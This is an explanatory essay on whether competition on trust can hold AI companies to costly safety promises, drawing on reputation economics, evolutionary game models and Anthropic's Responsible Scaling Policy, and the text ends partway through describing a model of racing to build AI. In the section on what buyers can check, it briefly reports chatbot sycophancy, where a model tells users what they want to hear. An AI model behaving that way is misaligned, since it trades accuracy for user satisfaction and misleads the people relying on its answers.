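# Can competing on trust keep AI companies to costly safety promises?

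## What does it mean for an AI company to compete on trust?

Companies that develop advanced AI models sell access to individuals, businesses and governments. Many also make public promises about their conduct, such as not showing advertisements, or holding back a dangerous model until they have made it safe. A company competes on trust when it wins customers because they believe it will keep promises that rivals do not make or do not keep. If trust brings in enough business, the company can afford to keep promises that would otherwise be a burden, and nobody has to force it to do so.

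If competing on trust kept companies to their safety promises, it would be useful, because the law requires less than some companies promise. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most capable models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The company has one document for complying with such laws and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it describes as voluntary and as sometimes going beyond what regulators require. The company can withdraw any commitment that goes beyond the law.

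### The race to the top

AI companies might profit from being trusted because their business customers have to answer for what the models do. A bank that builds a customer-service tool on an AI model is responsible when the tool invents a refund policy or leaks an account number. The bank therefore wants a model that behaves predictably, and will choose, perhaps even pay extra for, a supplier it trusts. On this argument, that supplier grows and its rivals lose sales until they raise their own safety standards to match. The first company then has to improve again to stay ahead. This is called a "race to the top", as opposed to a race in which companies cut corners to keep up with each other.

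Anthropic has made the idea one of its company values. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes building trustworthy systems as a collective responsibility and adds "and the market agrees". Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told a Stanford audience in 2026 that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, that businesses are risk-averse, and that "It's actually really good for business to be safe" (McDowell, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that "Businesses value trust and reliability." He also argued that a company that depends on consumers' attention will drift towards advertising and addictive products, while one that sells to businesses has incentives closer to its customers' interest in safety.

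Some customers back this up. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's own clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Anthropic's undated brochure *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI* quotes an executive at the software company nCino who said that a supplier's trust and security policy was among the first things his firm asked about. But a seller picks the testimonials in its own brochure, and the same executive also praised the model's performance.

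The second half of the claim, that rivals must follow, rests on different evidence. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that Dario Amodei hoped the RSP would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the RSP's first publication in September 2023. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) points out that regulatory pressure on all the companies at once could also explain the similarity. Even if Anthropic's example did influence its rivals, customers may have played no part. A rival can copy a safety policy to please governments or its own staff without having lost any sales, so the spread of these frameworks is weak evidence that trust wins customers.

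### Why the careful company might lose

The opposing view is that a company that skips the cost of safety will be faster and cheaper, and will win. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe how this could happen. Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and coming first is worth more than coming second. If one spends less on safety and testing to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and the others' get worse, which gives them a reason to cut their spending too. Once all of them have cut, they are in roughly the same positions as if none had, but their products are more dangerous. Every company might have preferred that nobody cut, but none could ensure that alone.

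The argument depends on there being some advantage to going first, and Askell and colleagues concede that there isn't always one, since a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not race to the bottom. They answer that regulation, liability and market forces together make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. If that is right, we can learn little from the drug industry about how well customers would do this without regulation and liability.

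Anthropic now makes a version of this argument too. In version 3.0 of its RSP, from February 2026, it warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it adds that this has not yet happened. The same month, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Dario Amodei had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

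The two stories could easily be true of different promises, but it is hard to believe both about the same promise. If customers reward a safeguard, a rival without it should be losing ground. So it helps to separate the things companies promise.

### Four kinds of promise

Some promises concern how a company treats its users, such as whether it shows them advertising and what it does with their data. For example, Anthropic pledged in *Claude is a space to think* to keep Claude free of advertising.

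Other promises concern the product's reliability. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, meaning that it follows instructions and rarely makes things up. A company that sells its model on this basis is promising that the model will stay reliable.

A company may also promise to refuse certain uses or customers. Anthropic restricts sales of its services to companies controlled by the People's Republic of China, and says this costs it significant short-term revenue.

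Finally, a company may promise to stop or delay development under some condition. This is usually an if-then commitment, in which the company promises to put a stated safeguard in place, or delay, if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic loosened that promise in February 2026, according to The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026).

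Company statements tend to call all of this "safety", which hides important differences. When Daniela Amodei explained why safety is good for business, her examples were customers who do not want a model that makes things up or produces harmful answers. That is good reason to expect customers to pay for reliability, but not yet reason to expect them to reward a company for pausing development.

### What makes a promise costly, and what makes it credible

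A costly commitment is a public promise that will at some point require the company to give up revenue, speed or market share. Askell and colleagues write that testing and safety research take money, staff and time, and that the delay may lose the company its lead over competitors. They add that some safeguards make the product perform worse, as a speed limit does for a self-driving car, and that some promises rule out a profitable product, such as a facial recognition system that would threaten civil liberties.

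A pledge to hold back dangerous models requires no sacrifice until a model is dangerous, which can be years later. Daniela Amodei told the Stanford audience that safety and commercial interest had been completely in alignment until pretty recently. If so, Anthropic's conduct in those years is poor evidence of what it will do when the two conflict. She then described a more recent conflict, in which Anthropic held back a new class of model, called Mythos, because of its potential for cyberattacks, although customers wanted it. Her brother gave an older example in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he thought the delay had real commercial consequences. He did not describe this sacrifice as keeping a public promise, so it is better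 evidence of the company's priorities than of the strength of its commitments.

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe, because the promiser either can't break it or would lose more than it gained by doing so. The more a promise costs to keep, the more the company saves by breaking it, and the larger the penalty has to be before anyone should believe the promise. A court might impose the penalty, or customers might by leaving. If the company is competing on trust, most of the penalty has to come from customers.

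Wording also affects the penalty. In its advertising pledge, Anthropic says it will be transparent about its reasons if it needs to revisit its approach. The 2026 version of the RSP introduced safety goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". A company that changes course in a way its promise allowed has not strictly broken its word, and it can expect less anger. Such wording may well be more honest than an absolute promise that the company doubts it can keep, but it gives customers less to rely on.

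### What a buyer can check

Customers can only punish a breach they find out about. Economists sort products by how buyers learn their quality, a scheme that goes back to Phillip Nelson in 1970. Buyers can judge some goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before purchase, and others, such as wine, only by using them (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which have qualities that buyers cannot check even after use. Repairs are the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) describe a customer who still worries after paying the bill, because the expert may have charged for work he never did or done unnecessary work.

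Users can check whether a company keeps some of its promises about how it treats them, but not others. Anyone can see an advertisement next to a conversation, so a company could hardly break a simple no-advertising pledge in secret. But a user cannot see whether the company has kept a copy of the conversation or trained a model on it. Advertising can also be hidden. Anthropic notes that if advertisers could influence a model's answers, users might struggle to tell whether a recommendation was commercially motivated.

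Buyers mostly learn how reliable a model is by using it. A business can run a model on its own tasks for a month and count the mistakes, and it can compare several suppliers before signing a contract. Reliability is therefore where the race to the top is most likely to work. But a month's trial may not turn up a rare failure, and users who lack the expertise to spot a wrong answer learn nothing from receiving one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, which raises users' satisfaction while lowering reliability. Customers who judge a sycophantic model by how satisfied they are will overrate its reliability.

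When a company turns away a customer, that customer knows, but other customers generally do not. They have to rely on the company's word or on whatever journalists can discover.

Promises to stop or wait are almost entirely credence qualities. To check one, a buyer would have to know what an unreleased model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough. Even the developer may not know whether its model has reached the capability level that triggers the promise, whereas a mechanic at least knows whether a part was broken. Anthropic reports that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous,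 and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. A company can therefore break a promise that depends on such a threshold without anyone, inside or outside the company, being able to say when.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues generalize from such problems using the economist George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons": when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones with the same marketing, they discount every seller's claims equally, and the company that paid for safety cannot charge for it. They think openness does not fully solve this, because a company that publishes its system's weaknesses gives plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids that risk. This diagnosis suits their case for independent certification, and "equally" seems too strong for reliability, which business customers do compare. The argument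 is much harder to dismiss for qualities that nobody outside the company can observe.

### Whom the promise protects

Even if customers could see everything, they might not pay for a promise that benefits somebody else. Economists call third-party harm, which falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller, a negative externality. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. A failure could have hurt the people in the car, who had a reason to pay for better brakes, but also pedestrians, who had no part in the sale. Their AI example is software that courts use to estimate the risk posed by people awaiting trial. If it is biased, it harms the accused, who did not buy it. Companies will tend to spend too little on preventing harms like these because the harms don't reduce their revenue.

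Promises about user treatment and reliability mainly protect the customer, while refusals and pauses mainly protect other people, sometimes against the customer's wishes. Daniela Amodei described customers' response to the Mythos decision as "I really want access to that model". The delay protected people whose software still had unpatched holes, most of whom presumably took no part in that discussion.

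Some safeguards protect both customers and the public. Defences against users who try to trick a model into misbehaving can stop it from revealing a client's secrets and from explaining how to make a bioweapon, so a business that pays to protect its secrets also gives the public some protection against bioweapons. But a supplier cannot count on such overlap. Askell and colleagues recount that Microsoft warned in 2018 that others could misuse facial recognition to violate privacy or suppress political speech, and called for regulation that would require companies to invest in safeguards. Microsoft would have had less need to call for regulation if it had expected its customers to pay for those safeguards.

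### What the evidence has to show

Whether trust can sustain a costly promise therefore depends on several questions that evidence can, at least in principle, settle. One is whether a trust premium exists, meaning extra profit per customer that a company earns because people trust it and would lose if they caught it breaking its promise. A test for this premium has to separate trust from product quality, since either could explain fast growth. In 2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published survey data that put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third and OpenAI's at 25%. OpenAI disputed the figures. Kahn thought Claude won customers largely by doing their work better, especially in programming. He added that rival models were considerably cheaper, and that businesses might stop paying extra as the performance gap narrowed.

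There is more evidence that people believe in a premium for trust than that the premium exists. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. But only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

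It also matters whether anyone can see a breach soon enough to act on it. Even then, the breach doesn't hurt the company unless customers leave or at least threaten to. Opinion polls are a poor guide to whether they will. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. People can lack that confidence and still use the product, particularly if moving to a rival would mean losing money, time or data, which economists call a switching cost.

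Finally, a company may keep a safety promise that does not protect its paying customers, for reasons unrelated to sales. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case, and note that the people who run and staff AI companies often care about the consequences of their work. Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had funded research into the inner workings of its models for about four years, while competition was fierce and the work had no commercial value. A kept promise is therefore not enough to show that a company kept it because trust was good for business. That depends on what the company stood to lose by breaking it, which has to be examined case by case.

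## When is a good reputation worth more than breaking a promise?

A company that breaks a promise usually gains at first, through lower costs or an earlier launch, and loses later, when customers find out and leave. The standard economic account of this trade-off comes from Klein and Leffler (1981), who asked in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* when the prospect of repeat business is enough to make a firm deliver the quality it promised.

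### Why honesty needs a profit margin

Klein and Leffler assume that a firm has no reason to be honest except its reputation. In their model, no court enforces the promise, and managers care only about money. Buyers can recognise goods below some minimum quality before paying, but they can only tell a good product from one of minimum quality by using it. If a firm cheats one buyer, all the others hear of it, and none trusts that firm again.

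Losing its customers doesn't hurt a firm if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good version, because an honest firm then earns nothing above its costs on future sales. If it secretly makes the minimal version and charges the price of the good one, it profits for one period, so it will cheat. Buyers can work this out too, so they refuse to pay more than the minimal version is worth, and the good version disappears from the market. Nobody is fooled, but people who would gladly have paid for quality can't buy it.

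A lasting price above cost can keep a firm honest, because the firm then has future profit to lose. The margin also makes cheating more tempting, since a cheat collects it too and may expand sales to collect more. But the cheat collects it for only one period, while the honest firm goes on collecting it. At a high enough price, honesty is more profitable unless cheating would let the firm expand enormously. Klein and Leffler calculate that, with an interest rate of 5%, this holds as long as the cheat would not increase its output by more than twenty times. Their exception is money, which costs almost nothing to produce, so a private issuer could cheat on a vast scale. An AI company is probably far from that extreme, because it has to pay for computing each time a customer uses its model.

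Klein and Leffler call the margin "protection money" that buyers pay for performance. Buyers will pay it only where quality matters enough to them. Klein and Leffler cite aspirin in 1978, when unbranded products had 7% of the ordinary market but only 1% of the children's market. Parents apparently paid more for assurance when the patient was a child. The figures fit the theory, but they show only that buyers wanted reassurance, not that the brands would have cut corners without the extra profit.

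### What a brand adds

In this model, large margins don't lead new firms to undercut the old ones, because buyers who understand the situation take a low price as a sign that the seller has too little to lose. Firms compete instead by spending on things that would become worthless if their reputation collapsed, such as a logo, an expensive shopfront or an advertising campaign. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral, which the firm forfeits if it cheats.

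Money a firm has already spent can reassure buyers. The firm cannot get it back whatever it does next, so the spending alone gives it no reason to behave well. But buyers can infer that the firm would not have spent so much unless it expected good margins for years, and it would lose those margins if it behaved badly. An advertisement that looks expensive can therefore reassure buyers even if it contains no information about the product.

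On this reasoning, the size of an investment matters less than how much of it the company could recover. A data centre costs far more than an advertising campaign, but the company could rent the chips to another developer. It couldn't resell a campaign that presents it as the trustworthy choice if customers stopped believing it.

Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, found a gap in the argument about brands. If every firm has the same costs and buyers know them, buyers learn nothing from conspicuous spending, and no firm gains by it. Buyers can learn from it when some firms can produce quality more cheaply than others and they cannot tell which. Rasmusen and Perri also describe a pessimistic outcome in which buyers expect every newcomer to cheat and so buy from none of them. A sufficient margin thus makes honesty possible but does not guarantee it, because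 a newcomer that nobody trusts has no future sales to protect and would indeed cheat.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explains a trusted firm's price premium as repayment for the losses it took to build its reputation. An unknown firm can only charge the price of a minimum-quality product, even if it makes a better one that costs more, so it loses money until buyers learn what it sells. With free entry, the later premium provides only an ordinary return on that loss. A company that charges more because people trust it may therefore have no monopoly power.

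### A simplified condition

A simplified version of these models shows how large the margin has to be. Suppose a customer brings in a yearly profit of m while the company keeps its promise, and breaking the promise would save a further k per customer each year. Let r be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the company marks down future money. A profit of m a year that starts next year and never stops is worth m/r today. At a discount rate of 10%, for example, $1 a year is worth $10.

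This simplification holds prices and sales fixed, treats all customers alike, and assumes that the profit would otherwise continue forever. It also treats all of m as a trust premium.

Suppose first that customers notice a breach within the year and all of them leave. The company gains k once and loses m/r. Honesty pays when m/r is at least k, or in other words when

m ≥ rk.

Rasmusen and Perri derive the same condition from their version of the Klein–Leffler model. If the saving k is $10 and r is 10%, the yearly profit m only has to be $1, because the company gets the saving for one year but would have earned the profit indefinitely.

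Now suppose that customers catch a breach with probability d each year, and all leave when they do. A year of cheating still gains k, but the expected loss is only d times m/r. Honesty then requires

m ≥ (r/d)k.

If the chance of discovery is 5% a year, the required profit, m, is $20, because the company can expect to cheat for about twenty years before anyone notices. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), an earlier draft of the 1983 article, similarly shows that a low chance of detection acts like a higher discount rate. It gives safety features as an example of something that is hard to judge even after purchase. Delay also raises the required profit, from $1 to $3.31 if customers always discover a breach but only after three years.

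Finally, suppose that everyone discovers the breach within the year but only a share s of customers leaves. The rest stay although they know about it, so the company can go on saving k on each of them. Per original customer, keeping the promise is worth

m + m/r,

while breaking it is worth

(m + k) + (1 − s)(m + k)/r.

Honesty pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

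m ≥ k(1 + r − s)/s.

If half the customers leave, m has to be $12. If 5% leave, it has to be $210.

| What happens after a breach | Condition for honesty | Profit needed when k = $10 and r = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Customers notice within the year and all leave | m ≥ rk | $1 |
| Customers notice with a yearly chance of 5%, then all leave | m ≥ (r/d)k | $20 |
| Customers notice within the year and half leave | m ≥ k(1 + r − s)/s | $12 |
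| Customers notice within the year and 5% leave | m ≥ k(1 + r − s)/s | $210 |

A 5% departure rate gives a company much less reason to keep its promise than a 5% detection rate does. If customers are slow to catch a breach, the company still risks losing all of them one day, but if 95% know about it and stay, the company no longer risks losing them over it. If the company could break the promise for only one year before having to restore it, a 5% departure rate would also require a profit of $20. The other $190 comes from the savings the company keeps making on the customers who stay.

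As the discount rate falls towards zero, so does the profit needed to keep a company honest in the first two cases. With 5% of customers leaving, the profit needed never falls below $190, no matter how patient the company is. The common argument that a company will keep its word if it thinks about the long term therefore holds only if enough customers would leave, and how many do is an empirical question.

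The strength of a no-advertising pledge depends mostly on s, because a breach would be obvious. For a promise to delay a dangerous model, both d and s are likely to be small.

It also matters what goes into m, because a company can make a loss overall and still earn more from each customer than it spends serving them. Allen (1984), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, showed that a price that only covers average cost can support high quality if it exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. An AI developer that has already paid to train a model is often in this position. Its annual accounts may show no profit, but it would still lose money if a customer left, so its reputation can be worth protecting.

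The law can help by reducing k. In Shapiro's model, a minimum quality standard lowers the premium needed to sustain any quality above the minimum, because a cheating seller can't cut quality as far. If regulation already requires every developer to run certain tests, a company that breaks a stronger voluntary promise saves only the cost of what it promised beyond those tests.

### An uncertain future and a large temptation

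Real companies don't expect their profits to last for ever. Suppose a company has a chance h each year of losing its market for a reason unrelated to a breach, such as a rival releasing a better model. Future profits are then worth less, and r in the first two conditions becomes (r + h)/(1 − h). If h is 20%, a discount rate of 10% becomes an effective rate of 37.5%. The required profit rises from $1 to $3.75 when customers catch the breach immediately, and from $20 to $75 when they have a 5% chance of catching it each year. Keeping the promise doesn't reduce h in this model, so a higher h gives the company less reason to keep it. The number of rivals would affect both h and how much profit the company has to lose.

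A good reputation can't keep a company to its promises if customers know when it will stop selling. In its last period the company has no future sales to protect, so it will cheat, and buyers will pay only for minimal quality. That leaves it nothing to protect in the period before, so it will cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler point out that this collapse requires buyers to know a date beyond which the firm will not exist. If the date is uncertain, a price premium can still deter cheating. An AI company might come close to this situation without going out of business if it believed that the first developer to reach some level of capability would no longer need its customers' goodwill.

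Growth lowers the requirement. If the profit at stake grows by 5% a year, the requirement in the simplest case falls from $1 to about $0.48. Klein and Leffler likewise find that growing firms need smaller premiums. This should help AI companies, whose markets have grown quickly. But a growing company also gains many customers who never heard about its past conduct, and Klein and Leffler note that an inflow of uninformed buyers raises the required premium.

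Laboratory experiments support the idea that people behave better when they expect to meet again. In *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, Dal Bó had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Chance decided after each round whether the game continued, and players cooperated more when it was more likely to continue. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from many such experiments and found that cooperation was more likely when the incentives could support it. However, an AI company's customers often can't see what the company did and respond immediately, as players in a laboratory can.

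So far we have assumed that k is the same every year, but in practice the gain from breaking a promise can change suddenly. If a company earns $5 a year per customer and r is 10%, its future profit is worth $50 per customer. If all its customers would notice a breach and leave, it will turn down any one-off gain below $50 per customer. It might do so for twenty years and build up an excellent record. But if it then has a chance to gain $60 per customer, breaking the promise is more profitable. The record helped the company earn its $5 margin, but the decision depends only on what it can gain now and what it can still lose.

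Klein (1996), in *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, describes a business relationship as having a self-enforcing range, within which both sides do better by honouring the agreement. If market conditions change enough to push the relationship outside that range, one side takes advantage of the other. An AI company could face its largest temptation to break a safety promise exactly when the promise matters most, because the model that most needs holding back may also be the one that would bring in the most money.

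### What if customers don't share what they know?

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers pass on information at no cost and never forget it. They do so to show that even perfect communication does not ensure honesty without a margin, and they acknowledge that the margin must be larger when communication is poor. The market for AI is far from this assumption, because a business that discovers a supplier's breach may have signed a confidentiality agreement or may not want to advertise that it chose badly.

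Reputation can reward better firms even when buyers judge quality imperfectly after using the product. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) found that such firms still end up with more customers, because fewer of their buyers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* argues that a few discerning customers can be enough to maintain quality, since the firm wants to keep their business too. A bank with its own security team might play this role for an AI company's smaller clients, but only for the qualities the bank has a reason to check.

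Reputation also works less well when customers can't tell bad luck from cheating, which may happen because even an honest firm sometimes delivers a bad product. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, shows that if buyers leave after every failure, good relationships end needlessly and the honest firm has less future profit to protect. Reputation is especially weak for goods such as research, which disappoint most of the time even when the seller does its best. Language models make errors whether or not their developer has kept its promises, so customers who never forgive errors reduce the reward for being careful, but if they forgive too readily, a careless developer can keep their business.

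Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, drop the assumption of free information and make checking expensive. They define trust as checking less often. In their model, users and AI developers meet repeatedly, and each developer supplies either a safe system, which costs extra to make, or an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty from a regulator or court. Users can follow any of five strategies:

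- They adopt the system every time without checking.
- They never adopt it.
- They check every time and stop using it after a breach.
- They check until they have seen several safe rounds in a row, and then check only occasionally.
- They start by checking every time, but check only occasionally once they have seen several unsafe rounds in a row.

The model is evolutionary. People copy others who are doing well rather than calculating the best strategy in advance, so successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out.

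The payoffs in the main simulations show why checking is hard to sustain. A developer earns 4 each round that a user adopts its system, minus 0.5 if the system is safe or, under the weakest penalty, 0.1 if it is unsafe. Over ten rounds with a user who never checks, a safe developer earns 35 and an unsafe one earns 39. With a user who checks and leaves after the first breach, the unsafe developer earns only 3.9. So if everyone else adopts without checking, only about 12% of users have to check for safe developers to earn more. But once all developers are safe, users who check do slightly worse than those who don't, because checking reduces their payoff. Others then stop copying them, and their numbers shrink until unsafe developers earn more again.

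Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can be stable. In the first, developers supply unsafe systems and nobody adopts them, which is stable when an unsafe system does its user more harm than good. In the second, everybody adopts unsafe systems, which is stable when users still gain from them and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. In the third, developers supply safe systems and everybody adopts them, which is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. Every user has stopped checking by then, so none would leave after a breach, and only the penalty restrains the developer.

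Before the model settles, the cost of checking makes a large difference. With the penalty at 0.1, well below the cost of safety, developers still converged on safe systems when the cost of checking was low. At a checking cost of 0.5, behaviour cycled as users relaxed, developers cut corners, and users became vigilant again. At a cost of 1, more users first adopted the technology without checking, developers exploited this, and users then abandoned it. In another version, simulated users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying each other. Because they kept experimenting, some cautious users remained, and safe development persisted at higher checking costs.

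The paper concludes that lasting safety needs both easy checking and meaningful penalties. Its results suggest that when checking is easy, vigilant customers can achieve a lot even under a weak penalty, but they give no reason to expect those customers to stay vigilant. This is awkward for AI companies, because a company that wins trust also removes some of the scrutiny that made it behave well.

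In the model, developers don't compete for the same user, and users are much more alike than real ones. The penalty applies to every unsafe system that someone adopts, whereas a real regulator would have to discover the problem first. The model also assumes that the harm falls on the user. If an unsafe system mainly endangered other people, users could be quite happy with it, and that is the condition under which everyone in the model adopts unsafe AI.

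### What if the people in charge care about the promise?

Klein and Leffler also assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of repeat business, but it may not be true of a particular company. Suppose the founders who control an AI company would give up $6 per customer each year to avoid breaking a promise. A saving of $10 would then tempt them only as much as $4 would tempt an owner who cared only about profit. Every requirement in the table would fall by 60%, to $0.40, $8, $4.80 and $84. If the founders would give up $10 or more, they would keep the promise even if breaking it lost them no customers.

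Staff can have a similar effect on managers who don't care at all. If engineers would resign over a breach, the company has to pay to replace them and may fall behind in the meantime. Suppose this costs the equivalent of a one-time $50 per customer. If only 5% of customers leave, the required profit then drops from $210 to $110. Staff may also notice a breach that nobody outside the company could detect.

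The concern that founders and staff have for safety is probably the most important reason the basic model is too pessimistic. But that concern has to be large compared with the saving from breaking the promise, and the saving may grow. Founders can also lose control to investors, or leave. And customers can't see how much anyone inside the company cares.

That uncertainty affects dishonest companies as well. *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises work begun in 1982 by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, on players who do not know what type of opponent they face. If customers think a company might be sincere, an insincere company has a reason to act like a sincere one and share its reputation. This protects customers while it lasts, but it is profitable only while the reputation is worth more than the company would save by breaking its promise. During that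 time, customers cannot tell the two companies apart by their conduct.

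## Does more competition make promises easier or harder to keep?

Competition affects a company's incentive to keep its promises in two opposite ways. Customers can punish a broken promise by leaving only if there is another supplier worth moving to, which is more likely when there are more rivals. But rivals also push prices down, so the company earns less from each customer and loses less when one leaves.

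### How rivals keep a trusted company working hard

A monopolist with an excellent reputation may have little reason to keep working hard. Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, takes this problem from earlier work by Bengt Holmström. Suppose customers can see whether a firm's product turns out well but not how hard the firm works, and even a hard-working firm sometimes fails. After a long run of successes, customers are so sure the firm is good that they blame the next failure on bad luck and keep paying. A monopolist therefore can't be relied on to work hard forever.

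For example, suppose a good firm succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 50%, and customers initially think a firm is equally likely to be either. After ten successes in a row, they are 99.7% sure the firm is good. One failure then lowers that to only 98.6%, which would hardly affect what they are willing to pay a monopolist.

With rivals, the same failure can drive away all the firm's customers. If another firm with ten straight successes charges the same price, customers do slightly better by switching, and if switching is free they all will. So however good its reputation, a firm has to keep customers believing it is at least as good as its rivals. Hörner shows that there can be a stable outcome in which customers leave after a single bad result and good firms therefore always work hard. In that outcome, new firms sell at a loss and raise their prices as they build a record of success,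 but good firms that are merely unlucky lose their customers too. In gentler versions, a firm that fails can keep some customers by cutting its price, but good conduct then survives only if it costs the firm very little.

The argument depends heavily on free switching. In the example, moving to the rival raises a customer's chance of a good result by less than half a percentage point, so even a small switching cost would stop customers from moving. Hörner acknowledges that the basic model fails for this reason. Customers also need reliable information about other firms' reputations, which they get from prices and from seeing whether other customers stay. When customers know little and improving quality is very expensive, Hörner doubts that competition alone will make a difference.

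This applies fairly well to the reliability of AI models, at least for businesses that can switch suppliers. Early rivals may have had a similar effect on Facebook while its users could still easily leave. But if a developer skips a safety test and nothing goes wrong, its customers see no bad result to react to, however many rivals it has.

### How a price war can remove the reason for honesty

In Klein and Leffler's account, rivals don't undercut the price that keeps a firm honest, because buyers take a lower price as a sign of poor quality. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, argues that rational buyers often have no reason to draw that conclusion.

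A temporary price cut gives a firm no extra reason to cheat, so long as buyers expect the price to recover. Cheating saves the firm the same amount whatever price it charged that year, and costs it future profit.

Suppose the good version costs $50 a year per customer to supply and the bad one $40. At a discount rate of 10%, a price of $51 is just enough to keep a firm honest. A firm with 100 customers cuts its price to $50.50 for one year and attracts 20 more, who stay when the price returns to $51. It earns $60 that year instead of $100, but $120 a year from then on. It gives up $40 to gain $20 a year, which is worth $200 today. Buyers can still trust the cheaper offer, because the one-off saving from cheating and the future profit at stake have both grown by 20%, leaving cheating no more tempting than before.

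Every firm can reason this way, so the price of $51 doesn't last. But if everyone expects lower prices from then on, no firm expects enough future profit to make honesty worthwhile. Kranton shows that firms can't sustain high quality if a price cut (1) wins enough lasting business to repay the lost income and (2) doesn't make the firm's customer numbers more erratic. The second condition matters because a firm with unusually many customers this year, and few expected next year, would be tempted to cheat its current customers.

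In Kranton's model, all customers learn about every breach after buying and refuse to pay for the firm's promises again. Even this isn't enough to make firms keep their promises, so better information wouldn't solve the problem. But Kranton assumes that firms don't punish each other for cutting prices. If they could tacitly agree to keep prices up, they could preserve their margins.

Medieval guilds openly combined quality rules with limits on competition. German butchers' guilds forbade members to mix worm-eaten meat into sausages, and guilds restricted apprenticeships and banned work after nightfall to limit competition. Guilds had an interest in describing both kinds of rule as protecting quality, so their history is only suggestive. The modern evidence that Kranton reviews is thin and mixed. One study found that more profitable American airlines were safer, especially among small carriers,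 although good management could explain both the profits and the safety. Another found that advertising lowered both the price and the quality of optometrists' services. But a study of routine legal work in Britain found that competition lowered prices and left customers more satisfied.

Hörner and Kranton disagree about how customers interpret an unexpected price cut. In Hörner's model, customers take it as a sign of a bad firm and stay away, though Hörner concedes that sophisticated customers might read it differently. In Kranton's model, customers understand that a firm may charge less now to win lasting customers. An AI company that attracts businesses with a low introductory price, and keeps them because they have built their software around its model, is closer to Kranton's case. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) adds a complication by modeling a supply chain in which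 both the provider of a language model and the firms that buy access to it invest in safety.

When customers can check whether a promise is kept, competition can help much more by giving them somewhere else to go than it hurts by lowering profit margins. In the earlier example of a promise that costs $10 per customer each year, suppose new rivals raise the share of customers who would leave after a breach from 5% to 50%. The yearly profit needed for honesty then falls from $210 to $12, so competition would have to cut profits by more than 94% to cancel the benefit. But if customers can't see the breach, rivals lower the margin without making anyone more likely to leave, so the promise only becomes harder to keep.

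### Racing to be first

Companies also compete on speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

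A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

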